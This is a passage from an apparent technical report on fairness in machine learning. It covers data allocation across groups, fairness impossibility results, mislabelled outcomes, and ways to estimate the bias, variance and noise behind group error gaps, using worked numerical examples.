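| 90 / 10 (proportional) | 6.1% | 15.0% | 8.9 | 7.0% |
| 75 / 25 (lowest overall) | 6.3% | 9.0% | 2.7 | 6.6% |
| 60 / 40 | 6.7% | 7.5% | 0.8 | 6.8% |
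| 50 / 50 | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0 | 7.0% |

With p = 1, the rule divides examples in proportion to the square root of each group's share. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1, which gives a 75/25 split. Moving from 90/10 to 75/25 raises A's error by 0.2 points and lowers B's by 6, so both the gap and the overall error fall. Moving on to an equal split closes the remaining 2.7-point gap but raises overall error by 0.4 points, back to its level at the proportional 90/10 split.

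That tie holds only for p = 1. If p is 0.5 and s² is 3.16, proportional sampling still gives group B an error of 15%, but the split that minimizes overall error is now about 81/19. It lowers B's error only to 12.3%, and overall error only from 9.0% to 8.9%. An equal split gives both groups an error of 9.5%, so closing the gap now raises overall error by half a point compared with proportional sampling. The more slowly error falls with data, the less oversampling the small group can improve average accuracy.

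The rule also gives more records to groups with a larger s. With p = 1, group B would get less than its 10% population share only if its s² were below a ninth of A's. With several groups, a fairly large one can also get more than its population share. In an example from Rolf and colleagues, the groups have prevalences of 68%, 30%, 1% and 1%. At p = 1 the rule gives the 30% group about 35% of the records and each of the smallest groups about 6%, so only the largest group gets less than its population share.

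The split that equalises errors follows a different rule. With equal floors, t = 0 and p = 1, two groups have equal errors when their numbers of records are proportional to their s², whatever their prevalences. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) gives a result of the same form for classifiers that use a single variable, where a zero gap requires sample sizes proportional to the groups' noise variances. A group with four times the other's noise variance would have to supply 80% of the records, even if it were 10% of the population.

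Between the 90/10 and 50/50 splits in the table, the overall error varies by less than half a point while group B's error more than halves. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similarly flat optimum in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*. They studied four groups, formed by combining a yes-or-no label with one other trait, such as photographs of water birds or land birds against a background of water or land. Assuming normally distributed variables, they calculated the accuracy of the best linear classifier for about 118,000 different mixes of the groups. Accuracy averaged equally over the groups was 0.921 for the balanced mix, and a tenth of all the mixes reached at least 0.918. These results don't depend on sample size, because each classifier is the best possible linear one for its training mix. A developer who cannot get perfectly balanced data may therefore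 lose little by stopping short of it.

Developers can also imitate a different split between groups by giving more weight to each existing record from a small group. Rolf and colleagues prove that this is usually worse than collecting data with that split. If a group's weight is above an optimum that depends on how much the loss varies within each group, collecting more of its records and weighting each one less gives the same training objective on average, with less variance.

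### When the floors differ

Suppose that group B's floor is 10% instead of 5%. The allocation rule does not depend on the floors, so the best split with p = 1 is still 75/25, which gives errors of 6.3% and 14%. An equal split gives 7% and 12%. This gap of 5 points is the difference between the floors. With ten times as many records, also split equally, the errors fall to 5.2% and 10.2%, but the gap is still 5 points.

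The developer can still close the gap completely by taking 84% of the records from group B. Both groups then have an error of 11.2%, compared with an overall error of 7.1% at the best split. Group B's error falls by 2.8 points and group A's rises by 4.9, so most of the narrowing is levelling down, even though the developer has added no constraint to the model. With 100,000 records, the developer would have to take only about 2% from group A to equalise the errors, and both groups would still have an error of 10.1%.

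More data can shrink the difference between two groups' errors without changing their ratio. If both floors are zero and sampling is proportional, the errors in the example are 1.1% for group A and 10% for group B with 10,000 records, and 0.11% and 1% with 100,000. The difference falls tenfold, but group B's error is still about nine times group A's.

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers to compare groups' errors by their ratio because a small difference can hide a disproportionate burden when errors are rare. Than also proves that for any learning method there is some noise-free task on which the expected ratio, with a lower limit on its denominator, is at least 1/4. This is weaker than Than's claim that finite samples alone make unequal errors unavoidable, even in tasks without noise, because equal errors above that limit have a ratio of 1, which also satisfies the bound.

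### One model for groups with different patterns

Rolf and colleagues take each group's learning curve as given. Fallah and colleagues instead derive the errors from a linear model that two groups share, although each group has its own best coefficients. A planner weights one group's error by λ and the other's by 1 − λ. The planner wants the model that minimises this weighted error with unlimited data, but a model trained on a finite sample differs slightly from it.

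In a model with a single coefficient, a small miss can change each group's error much more than it changes the average. Suppose the best value is 1 for the red group and 3 for the blue group, the groups have equal weights, and the variable has a mean square of 1 in both. The target is 2, where each group's avoidable error is 1, the squared distance from its own best value. If the sample produces 2.1 instead, the red group's avoidable error rises to 1.21 and the blue group's falls to 0.81, but their average rises only to 1.01.

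Missing the target slightly hardly changes the average error, because the target is where that error is lowest and its curve is flat. Neither group's own error is at its minimum there, so a small miss in either direction raises one group's error and lowers the other's. The typical miss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does this transfer of error between the groups, while the increase in average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Collecting four times as many records therefore cuts the increase in average error to a quarter but only halves the transfer. Someone who monitored only overall accuracy could conclude that the sample was large enough while one group's error was still noticeably higher than at the target.

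Whether a group does better or worse than it would at the target depends on which training set happens to be drawn. Fallah and colleagues prove, for a simple case with large samples, that each group does better with close to half of all possible training sets. Both groups can't do better with the same training set, because the target already minimizes the groups' weighted average loss.

These transfers cancel out on average over training sets if the developer already knows how the variables are distributed in each group. For example, a lender might have the files of all applicants but know the repayment outcomes of only a few. The misses still add error in every group. The groups share a model and therefore the same miss, but it adds more error in a group whose variables are more widely spread. If the spread is 2.5 times as wide in the blue group, the same miss adds 6.25 times as much error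 there.

Equal representation in the training data therefore does not necessarily expose groups equally to estimation error. Fallah and colleagues illustrated this with simulations of a 15-variable model. When each group supplied 30 records but the blue group's spread was 2.5 times as wide, the blue group's error rose more. When the spreads were equal, the errors rose by about the same amount in both groups, even though one supplied 50 records and the other 30.

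The best split also differs from the one given by Rolf and colleagues' rule. If noise and spread are the same in both groups, Fallah and colleagues' formula divides the records in proportion to the planner's weights, so weights of 90 and 10 give a 90/10 split rather than the 75/25 of the earlier example. In that example, group B needed extra records because only its own records could reduce its error. In the shared model, every record improves the coefficients that both groups use, so a small group does not need extra records to make up for its size. How far a developer should oversample a small group therefore depends on how much of the task is specific to that group.

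Another error appears if the developer must also learn how the variables are distributed. The target is a compromise between the groups' best coefficients that depends on both distributions, so misjudging either one shifts it. The resulting error grows with the squared distance between the two sets of coefficients. When the groups' variables have similar tails, an equal split of examples minimises the bound on this error. In the simulations, the best share of examples for a group moved from near its weight towards one half as the groups became more different. Fallah and colleagues call this error bias, but it shrinks as more examples are collected, so it is part of the reducible error.

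### What the predictions assume

All the sample-size results assume that new records come from the population the model will serve. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, t² × n^(−q) falls whenever the total number of records grows, so extra records from any group never increase the predicted error. In their skin-cancer data, however, leaving out one large study improved predictions for patients in the other studies.

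The allocation rules also require the developer to know each person's group when collecting the records. Rolf and colleagues assume that each person belongs to exactly one group. A hospital that balanced its records by sex and by ethnicity separately could still have very few records from women of one ethnic group, and the formula would not show the model's error on these women unless the hospital counted them as a separate group.

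Rolf and colleagues' closed formula for the best split requires the same exponent p for every group. If the exponents differ, the best split changes with the size of the training set. When they fitted curves to real data, the exponents often differed, and a range of constants fitted about equally well. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that such fits were very sensitive to which data points were included. This is probably because performance on some groups, including those defined by gender in a hospital dataset, did not improve when they made up a larger share of the records. For such a group, s is close to zero and oversampling does not help.

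Finally, the labels must be reliable for every group, because the best split only brings the model closer to whatever the labels record. A model designed around the majority may also learn slowly about a minority. That group then has a large s, so the formula allots it more records, when the proper remedy is a better model. Rolf and colleagues suggest that developers should ask why if a group's optimal share is far above its share of the population.

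## What more examples cannot fix

A learning curve flattens out at a level that more records of the same kind cannot lower. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) similarly divides unfairness into two parts. Aleatoric discrimination is inherent in the distribution of the data and would remain with unlimited records and computing power. Epistemic discrimination comes from how the model is developed, such as from a small training set or a poorly chosen learning method. More examples can reduce only the epistemic part.

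### The best accuracy under a fairness constraint

Suppose a hospital records one test result per patient. Groups A and B are the same size, and half of each group is ill. The test is right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B, whether or not the patient is ill. The best rule follows the test, so its overall accuracy is 80%, with a gap of 20 points between the groups. No rule can exceed 70% in group B, so closing the gap requires lowering group A's accuracy to 70%, for instance by reversing a random quarter of its predictions. If the developer tolerates a gap of 10 points, the best overall accuracy is 75%. Wang and colleagues call the curve through these points the fairness Pareto frontier. Data from another million patients would give more precise estimates of the 90% and the 70% but would not change the true values.

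Accuracy falls further if the model may not use group membership. It must then treat a positive test the same way in both groups, and the only rules with equal error rates ignore the test, which gives an accuracy of 50%.

With many variables, there are too many possible rules to list. Wang and colleagues instead describe each model by a small table that gives, for every combination of group and true outcome, the share of people who receive each prediction. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, the table has eight numbers. Accuracy is a weighted sum of these numbers and the gaps are differences between them, so standard optimisation software can find the best table quickly. But many tables correspond to no possible model. A table without errors would always be the best, but the recorded variables rarely permit perfect prediction. When Wang and colleagues ignored this restriction, the accuracy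 limit they computed was close to 100% however strict the fairness constraint.

They take the restriction from a theorem the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. Predictions cannot carry more information about group and outcome than the variables they come from, and the theorem turns this into an infinite list of inequalities that every achievable table satisfies. The algorithm finds the best table, adds the inequality that the table violates most as a constraint, and repeats. If estimation error is small, the result is an upper bound on accuracy. Any real model that meets the fairness constraint gives a lower bound, so the true limit lies between the two.

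On census incomes, COMPAS, German credit records and American high-school mathematics scores, the best existing adjustment methods came very close to the upper bound. Wang and colleagues conclude that developing more of them for these datasets brings diminishing returns, and cite a survey that had already counted nearly 400 such methods.

Wang and colleagues treated each dataset as the whole population, training on all of it and drawing their test records from it. This removes the shortfall caused by small samples, so a developer with only a small sample may still gain a lot from more records. The limit also depends on the variables they kept. For the census data these were sex, age band, hours worked, education, marital status and position in the household, and another informative variable could raise the limit.

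Missing values lower the best achievable accuracy. Wang and colleagues erased 10%, 50% or 70% of the entries for women in the census data and for Black defendants in COMPAS, but always 10% for men and for white defendants. They replaced each missing entry with the variable's most common value. As the share of missing entries rose in one group, the best achievable accuracy fell, and so did the accuracy of the adjusted models. In the hospital example, if half of group B's test results are missing, the best accuracy in that group drops from 70% to 60%, and so does the best overall accuracy at a zero gap. Adding patients whose records are just as incomplete would not help, but filling in the missing results would. "Inherent" therefore describes the data as recorded, which may reflect careless record-keeping more than anything about the patients.

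### Calibration against equal error rates

Some limits come from arithmetic and hold whatever the variables are. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links a group's base rate p, its two error rates, and its positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate).

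The formula follows from counting people. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. Multiplying this share by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share of the group that is falsely flagged, and dividing that by 1 − p gives the share of people without the outcome who are falsely flagged.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that in both groups 60% of flagged defendants reoffend and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Because the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with equal predictive value in both must have unequal false positive rates or unequal false negative rates, unless it produces no false positives.

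Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across the groups among people who do not. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and it can nearly meet them only if one of those two cases nearly holds. The proof assumes that the true probability of the outcome is known for every combination of recorded variables, so the result holds however large the sample is.

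### An accounting identity

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, ask how large the violations must be when a score cannot meet every condition. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome Y and a group indicator G, they prove that

net miscalibration + net imbalance = mean squared error × (P(G=1 | Y=1) − P(G=1 | Y=0)).

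Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates at the same score. Imbalance is the difference between their average scores at the same outcome. The weight on each difference is the share of people at that score or outcome times g(1 − g), where g is group 1's share of those people. The weight is therefore small when few people have that score or outcome, or when nearly all who do belong to one group.

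In this example, the model gives each of 300 patients in group A and 300 in group B (group 1) a score of 0.8 or 0.2.

| | Score 0.8: ill / healthy | Score 0.2: ill / healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 / 20 | 40 / 160 |
| Group B | 160 / 40 | 20 / 80 |

In both groups, 80% of the patients who score 0.8 are ill and 20% of those who score 0.2 are ill, so miscalibration is zero. Among ill patients, the average score is 0.733 in group B and 0.6 in group A. Among healthy patients, it is 0.4 in group B and 0.267 in group A. Both differences are 0.133, and each has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12, so net imbalance is 2 × 0.12 × 0.133 = 0.032. On the other side of the equation, the mean squared error is 0.16. Group B makes up 60% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones, a difference of 0.2, and 0.16 × 0.2 is also 0.032.

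The proof divides the 20-point gap between the groups' average scores, 0.6 and 0.4, into two parts. Across both groups, ill patients average 0.68 and healthy ones 0.32, a difference of 0.36. Illness is 20 points more common in group B, so if scores depended on the outcome alone, group B's average would be 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 points higher. The other 12.8 points must come from patients with the same outcome getting different scores in different groups. A more accurate score separates ill from healthy patients more widely, so the outcome accounts for more of the gap and the second part shrinks.

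Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows from the identity. If every miscalibration and imbalance is zero, the left side is zero, so either the mean squared error is zero or each group makes up the same share of ill people as of healthy people, which means the base rates are equal. For a yes-or-no classifier, the same argument shows that, except in these two cases, the two error rates, the predictive value, and the outcome rate among people the model does not flag cannot all match across groups. Chouldechova's formula gives a stronger result because it needs only the first three of these quantities.

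The next table compares the same patients under three scores. All three are calibrated overall, and the last uses better variables.

| | 0.5 for everyone | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Miscalibration (points) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Imbalance among ill patients (points) | 0 | 13.3 | 7.5 |
| Imbalance among healthy patients (points) | 0 | 13.3 | 7.5 |
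| Net total | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.018 |

Greater accuracy always lowers the net total, which is why Elzayn and Goldin describe accuracy and fairness as complements, but it need not lower every component. Moving from the first score to the second cuts the total by a third but creates an imbalance of 13.3 points where there was none. The sums are also signed, so an advantage for one group among ill patients can offset an advantage for the other among healthy patients, leaving a total near zero even when both gaps are large.

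Two groups can also have the same total error but different false positive and false negative rates. With a threshold of 0.5, the middle score misclassifies 20% of each group, but its false positive rate is 33% in group B and 11% in group A, and its false negative rate is 11% in group B and 33% in group A.

If 0.8 and 0.2 are the true probabilities given the recorded variables, the whole mean squared error of 0.16 is noise. Even with unlimited examples, the total would stay at 0.032, and only more informative variables could reduce it.

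On COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin trained four kinds of model on increasing numbers of variables, and the total unfairness they measured closely followed the mean squared error. Adjustment methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase both another kind and the total, because they reduced accuracy.

The link is looser when the outcome is a number such as a house price. Suppose an outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether it exceeds a half, so the model predicts 0.25 or 0.75. Suppose also that group 1 makes up 10% of people at every outcome in the lower half and 90% at every outcome in the upper half. The predictions are then calibrated and balanced for both groups, although they are imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ. For numerical outcomes, greater accuracy can even raise the total.

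### When the trade-off is real

Whether equalising errors must reduce accuracy depends on how well the recorded variables distinguish positive from negative cases in each group. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, call this a group's separability. They measure it with Chernoff information, which approximates the lowest error any rule can achieve, on a logarithmic scale. Their analysis assumes unlimited data. If two groups are equally separable, the best rule for each group also meets their criterion of equal false negative rates. If one group is less separable, the best rules have unequal rates, and equalising them means using a worse rule for at least one group.

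Their example uses exam scores with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, unqualified applicants average 0 and qualified ones 4. In the disadvantaged group the averages are 1 and 4, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified applicants less well. Half of each group is qualified. The best cut-off is 2 for the advantaged group, with an error rate of 2.3%, and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, with an error rate of 6.7%.

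An employer who wants equal false negative rates can lower the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2. That group's false negative rate falls to 2.3%, but its false positive rate rises to 15.9% and its overall error rate to 9.1%. Raising the advantaged group's cut-off to 2.5 instead would also equalise the rates, but it would increase that group's overall error rate to 3.7% without helping the disadvantaged group.

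Dutta and colleagues then add a second test for the disadvantaged group, on which unqualified applicants average 1 and qualified ones 2.

| Error rate in the disadvantaged group | Exam only | Exam and second test |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate rule | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Rule with a false negative rate of 2.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The second test eases the trade-off, but would remove it only if qualified and unqualified applicants averaged about 2.6 points apart on that test. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new variable improves separability exactly when it carries information about the outcome that the existing variables lack. Giving the same exam to more applicants from the same groups would change neither column.

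They also respond to the worry that extra tests burden people who are already worse off. They argue that applicants for jobs or treatment usually want the chance to show more than a form records, and that an employer can give the test to everyone. But if the test is just as informative for the advantaged group, it raises that group's separability too, and the difference may remain.

Dutta and colleagues also prove that for any fair rule that loses accuracy on the recorded data, there is an "ideal" distribution of variables on which the same rule is the most accurate one. In the example, the cut-off of 2 would be best for both groups if unqualified applicants in the disadvantaged group averaged 0, like those in the other group. They draw the bolder conclusion that accuracy on biased data is a poor measure. But the theorem shows only that such a distribution exists, not that it describes the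 applicants' real abilities, and several distributions can fit the same rule. The employer who lowers the cut-off will still hire more people recorded as unqualified.

### When the recorded labels are wrong

Chen and colleagues assume that the labels are correct. So do Dutta and colleagues, though they allow the variables to be distorted. Critics object that this use of the word "noise" treats the recorded labels as the truth. Where those labels are wrong, more examples can entrench the mistakes.

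Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people in each group have a disease with a typical and an atypical form. In group A, 180 cases are typical and 20 atypical. In group B, 100 are typical and 100 atypical. Doctors diagnose every typical case and no atypical ones, so the records list all the atypical patients as healthy. A model trained on a few hundred records does not yet distinguish the two forms well, so it flags 30% of atypical patients. With 50,000 records, it learns to flag none of them.

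| | Small training set | Large training set |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate against the records, A / B | 0.6% / 3% | 0% / 0% |
| Ill people the model really misses, A / B | 7% / 35% | 10% / 50% |

Judged by the recorded labels, the extra data closed the gap between groups and eliminated the model's errors. But the actual gap in missed illness grew from 28 percentage points to 40. No test that uses the same labels can detect this, whichever error rate it compares.

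One can fairly reply that this limits the theory's scope without refuting its mathematics, since some labels, such as a death or a loan default, are much less open to dispute than a diagnosis or an arrest. But the developer still has to establish which kind of label is in use.

Another option is to impose a fairness constraint, since the measured loss of accuracy may be an illusion, but this helps only if the model still ranks the hidden cases above healthy people. In the example, the records show illness in 18% of group A and 10% of group B, so equal selection rates would make the model flag 80 more people in group B. The model trained on 50,000 records gives atypical patients and healthy people the same score. If it chose the extra 80 at random from the 900 people it had not flagged, it would find about 9 of the 100 hidden cases and raise about 71 false alarms.

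The direct remedy is to collect better labels, for instance by giving a reliable test to a random sample of patients, whatever their doctors concluded. Learning curves for ordinary records don't show how much this kind of data collection would help. It is impossible where no reliable test exists, as with crimes that never lead to an arrest.

### Whose measure of error

A metric can mislead even when the labels are right. In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, Diaz and Madaio (2023) question the claim that models reliably improve as training sets grow, which rests on curves plotting one performance measure against the amount of data. They argue that any such measure is only a proxy for what people want from a system. Larger datasets and wider deployment bring in more communities, whose ideas of good performance may conflict, so a single measure is more likely to misrepresent quality for some of them.

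Suppose more data changes a hospital model's errors from 40 missed cases and 40 false alarms to 50 missed cases and 20 false alarms. Total errors fall from 80 to 70. But for patients who consider a missed case five times as bad as a false alarm, the harm rises from the equivalent of 240 false alarms to 270. This increase in harm differs from a group gap, which applies the same metric to both groups.

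Diaz and Madaio support the argument with other researchers' findings. For example, annotators from different demographic groups disagree about which texts are toxic, and Abeba Birhane and colleagues found that models trained on a larger image dataset were more likely to label Black people's faces as criminal. Diaz and Madaio did not run an experiment showing that conflicts between metrics grow with the size of a dataset. Their claim is a plausible reason to check improvement separately for each group, using that group's own priorities, but it does not show that more data usually makes any group worse off.

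### Whether a gap due only to noise is unfair

Even when the labels are sound and the model is as good as the variables allow, it may still make more errors for one group. By Proposition 1 of Chen and colleagues, closing that gap requires new information or a worse model for someone. People disagree about whether such a gap is morally wrong.

Some people don't consider the remaining gap unfair, because the groups differ in how predictable their outcomes are. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes this view using the term infra-marginality, which means that error rates and similar measures will usually differ between groups with different distributions, even when one model treats everybody alike. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimates for pretrial detention suggest that forcing these measures to match can do harm.

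The opposing view is based on the causes of the noise. Dutta and colleagues attribute the poorer separability of disadvantaged groups to historical differences in opportunity and representation, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that differential policing or unrepresentative samples may explain a difference in recorded base rates. On this view, an institution that chose a test that works for 90% of one group and 70% of the other cannot treat the result as unavoidable. It could buy a better test, or have a doctor examine the patients the model is least certain about.

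The two sides can agree about levelling down and still disagree about whether somebody could reasonably have reduced the noise and, if nobody could, who should bear the burden of the mistakes. The first question is partly empirical, and a developer can investigate it by trying new variables, but the second is a moral question that cannot be answered by estimating the noise.

Tong and colleagues tested how people judge such gaps. Their 85 participants, most of them with some technical background, read about a system that predicts cancer in two races. They learned how accurate a model was when trained on each race alone. They also learned either that both races had the same amount of data or that one had three or 20 times as much, or they got no information about the amounts. They then rated the fairness of three models on a scale from 1 to 7. One had the higher of the two accuracies for both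 races, one had the average for both, and one kept each race's separate accuracy.

When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no figures for them, participants rated the models with equal accuracy higher. When the separate models differed by 10 points, the model that kept the difference got the highest average rating. The ratings also depended on the amount of data. If the race with lower accuracy also had less data, the ratings of the three models did not differ significantly. If it had more data, so that a shortage could not explain its lower accuracy, participants rated the model that kept the gap significantly higher in three of four comparisons. They seem to have accepted a gap more readily when it appeared to come from a harder task than when it might have come from a shortage of data.

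Participants generally preferred a model that kept the gap to one that raised accuracy for the worse-served race to the level of the other without making anyone worse off. This is hard to explain as a considered view of fairness. Tong and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the separate accuracies as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that a model could close the gap this way. The sample was young, and Tong and colleagues kept only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey. They also analysed the ratings with a test meant for separate groups of people, although every participant rated all three models. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about public opinion, and they don't show whether the patients who bear the extra errors would agree.

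## Estimating the three terms on real data

The definitions of bias, variance and noise refer to many training sets and to the true distribution, but a hospital has only one sample. Resampling it gives a usable estimate of variance. A developer can calculate only bounds on noise, and these rest on assumptions. No general method separates bias from noise.

### Variance from retraining

The bootstrap imitates a fresh sample by drawing records at random from the existing one and putting each record back before the next draw. Some records then appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all. To estimate each group's variance, a developer can follow these steps:

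1. Set aside test records that no model will train on.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample as large as the remaining training set, and run the whole training procedure on it, including any tuning.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. For each test person, find the main prediction (the mean or the majority vote) and measure how far the models' predictions depart from it.
5. Average the result over the test people in each group.

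Chen and colleagues also suggest sample splitting, which trains each model on a different part of the data. Each part is smaller than the full training set, so this method measures the variance of models trained on less data, which is usually higher.

For error rates, another problem is that the sign of the variance term in Theorem 1 depends on the optimal prediction, which the developer does not know. James's variance effect avoids this because it depends only on the error rates of the individual models and of their majority vote. If the models err on 18% of group B on average and their majority vote errs on 14%, instability adds 4 percentage points to that group's error rate.

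### Bounds on noise

No model can have a lower error rate than the noise, so any model's error on a large enough test set is an upper bound on the noise, but finding a lower bound takes more theory.

One estimate of the noise comes from the nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts for each patient the recorded outcome of the most similar other patient. Suppose similar patients all have an 80% chance of disease, so that the noise is 20%. The rule is wrong whenever two such patients have different outcomes, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data, the rule's error rate is between N and 2N(1 − N), where N is the noise. A measured error rate of 32% therefore means the noise is between 20% and 32%.

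With limited data and many variables, the most similar patient may not be very similar. The rule then makes extra errors, and the calculated lower bound can rise above the true noise. If the developer looks for neighbours within each group, this problem is worse for the smaller group, which can then look noisier than it is.

Other bounds on the noise use the distance between the distributions of positive and negative cases. The Bhattacharyya bound uses ρ, a measure of how much the two distributions overlap. If half of the people are positive, the noise lies between ½(1 − √(1 − ρ²)) and ρ/2. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means Δ apart, ρ is e^(−Δ²/8).

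Dutta and colleagues' exam example shows how wide these bounds are. In the advantaged group, the means are 4 apart and the true noise is 2.3%, with bounds of 0.5% and 6.8%. In the disadvantaged group, the means are 3 apart and the true noise is 6.7%, with bounds of 2.7% and 16.2%. The ranges overlap, so the bounds alone could not show that one group is noisier.

Real data are seldom normally distributed, and different estimation methods can contradict each other. On the census income data, Chen and colleagues report a Bhattacharyya upper bound of 4% on the noise for men and a nearest-neighbour lower bound of 10%, which cannot both be right.

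No method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the noise without assumptions about the distribution. Chen and colleagues cite a 1999 theorem by András Antos and others for this, and a thought experiment shows why. A continuous measurement, such as a blood value, can be divided into a trillion tiny intervals. In one world, a single coin toss per interval fixes the outcome for every patient in it, so the measurement determines the outcome and the noise is zero. In the other world, a separate coin toss decides each patient's outcome, so the noise is 50%. Among 10,000 patients, the chance that any two share an interval is about 1 in 20,000. The records from the two worlds therefore look the same, and any estimate must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

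Some estimators approach the true noise with enough records, but nobody can say in advance how many they need. A developer who assumes that patients with similar measurements have similar risks rules out the first world and can then estimate the noise.

### Bias mixed with noise

Subtracting the estimated variance from a model's error leaves the sum of bias and noise. To separate the two in an error gap between groups, a developer must assume that both groups have the same noise, or almost none.

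Under squared loss, a developer can still compare two models, because the noise is the same for both and cancels. Suppose the first model has a mean squared error of 1.5 in group B, including 0.25 of variance, and the second has an error of 1.1, including 0.3 of variance. Subtracting the variance leaves 1.25 and 0.8, so the first model has 0.45 more bias. Since bias cannot be negative under squared loss, at least 0.45 of the first model's error is avoidable with the existing variables. For error rates, the developer can compare the two models' majority votes instead.

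Many neural networks estimate noise directly, by predicting a variance along with each outcome. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that these estimates include bias. A network learns the variance from the size of its own errors, so where its predictions are systematically off, its noise estimate includes the squared bias. If the true noise variance at a point is 0.5 and the predicted mean is off by 1, the network learns a variance of about 1.5.

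They illustrate this with an invented curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is simple on the right, where there is a lot. An ensemble of networks that had not learned the left side properly overestimated the noise there, while its estimate of reducible uncertainty stayed low.

A small group could easily be in the situation shown on the left side of that curve. A developer who trusted the estimates would conclude that the group's outcomes are inherently unpredictable and stop collecting data, when more records or a better model would have helped.

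### Extrapolating learning curves

The floor of a learning curve would give the sum of noise and lasting bias. Chen and colleagues tested whether extrapolation can find it, using artificial data with a known answer. The outcome was a quadratic function of one variable, plus noise that grew with the variable. The smaller group, 30% of the population, had more spread-out values and therefore more noise: 0.007, compared with 0.0003 for the other group. (The paper gives the random term a standard deviation of 1, but these noise levels correspond to 0.01.)

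They trained decision trees, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and linear models on 32 to 131,072 examples, fitting the trees 200 times at each size. They then fitted power laws to the errors at smaller sizes and extended the curves to larger ones. The curves missed the true error floors, the levels below which more data cannot reduce the error, even under clean conditions that real datasets rarely offer.

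At practical sample sizes, most of the error is reducible, so curves with very different floors can fit the same measurements. These two invented curves differ by less than 0.3 points at every size in the observed range.

| Training records | 0.8 × n^(−0.25) | 1.03 × n^(−0.35) + 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.3% | 25.6% |
| 400 | 17.9% | 17.7% |
| 1,600 | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 5.8% |
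| unlimited | 0% | 5% |

If each curve represented a different group, a developer with 1,600 records would see almost no gap and could not predict the gap that appears with more data. Extrapolation is more reliable for modest increases, such as doubling the training set.

### Sampling error in the gap

Before explaining a gap, the developer should check that it is not an accident of who was in the test set. With enough test records, each group's measured error is approximately normal around its true value, so Chen and colleagues propose a z-test. For error rates γ₀ and γ₁ measured on m₀ and m₁ people, the standard error of the difference is

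√(γ₀(1 − γ₀)/m₀ + γ₁(1 − γ₁)/m₁).

In the invented hospital that opens this report, the error rate was 12% among the 1,000 people in one group and 17.5% among the 200 in the other, a gap of 5.5 points. The standard error is 2.9 points, so the 95% margin is 5.6 points and the gap is just short of statistically significant. The 20-point gap in false negative rates is significant, but its margin is 15 points because group B has only 50 ill people.

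The smaller group accounts for 87% of the sampling variance in the first comparison. Testing another 1,000 people from group A would reduce the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.8, while testing another 200 from group B would reduce it to 2.2. Rare outcomes make the estimates even less precise. The intensive-care data that Chen and colleagues used include 583 Asian patients, of whom about 14% died. The quarter of them held out for testing would include only about 21 deaths, so an estimated false negative rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 points.

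Because the gap is an absolute value, sampling error also makes it look larger on average. If both hospital groups had a true error rate of 12%, the measured gap would still average about 2 percentage points.

Comparing the gaps of two models needs more care because the gaps can have opposite signs. If one model errs 5 points more often on group A and the other errs 5 points more often on group B, their signed gaps differ by 10 points even though they are the same size. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate both the sum and the difference of the signed gaps, and conclude that the gaps differ in size only if both results are too far from zero to be explained by chance.

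These tests treat the trained model as fixed. They do not show whether a model trained on another sample would have the same gap.

### Retraining the same model many times

For *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues trained several million models on COMPAS, German and Taiwanese credit records, old and new US census data, and mortgage applications from New York and Texas. For each task, they typically split the data into training and test sets 10 times (5 times for the largest datasets), drew 101 bootstrap samples from each training set, and trained a model on each sample. The models included random forests, decision trees and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability.

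The measure of instability was self-consistency, the chance that two of the models make the same prediction about a person. It is 1 if the models always agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so deploying one of these models would in effect decide their predictions by coin toss.

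Predictions were about equally inconsistent for white and non-white defendants. In the old census data, the models predicted men's incomes less consistently than women's.

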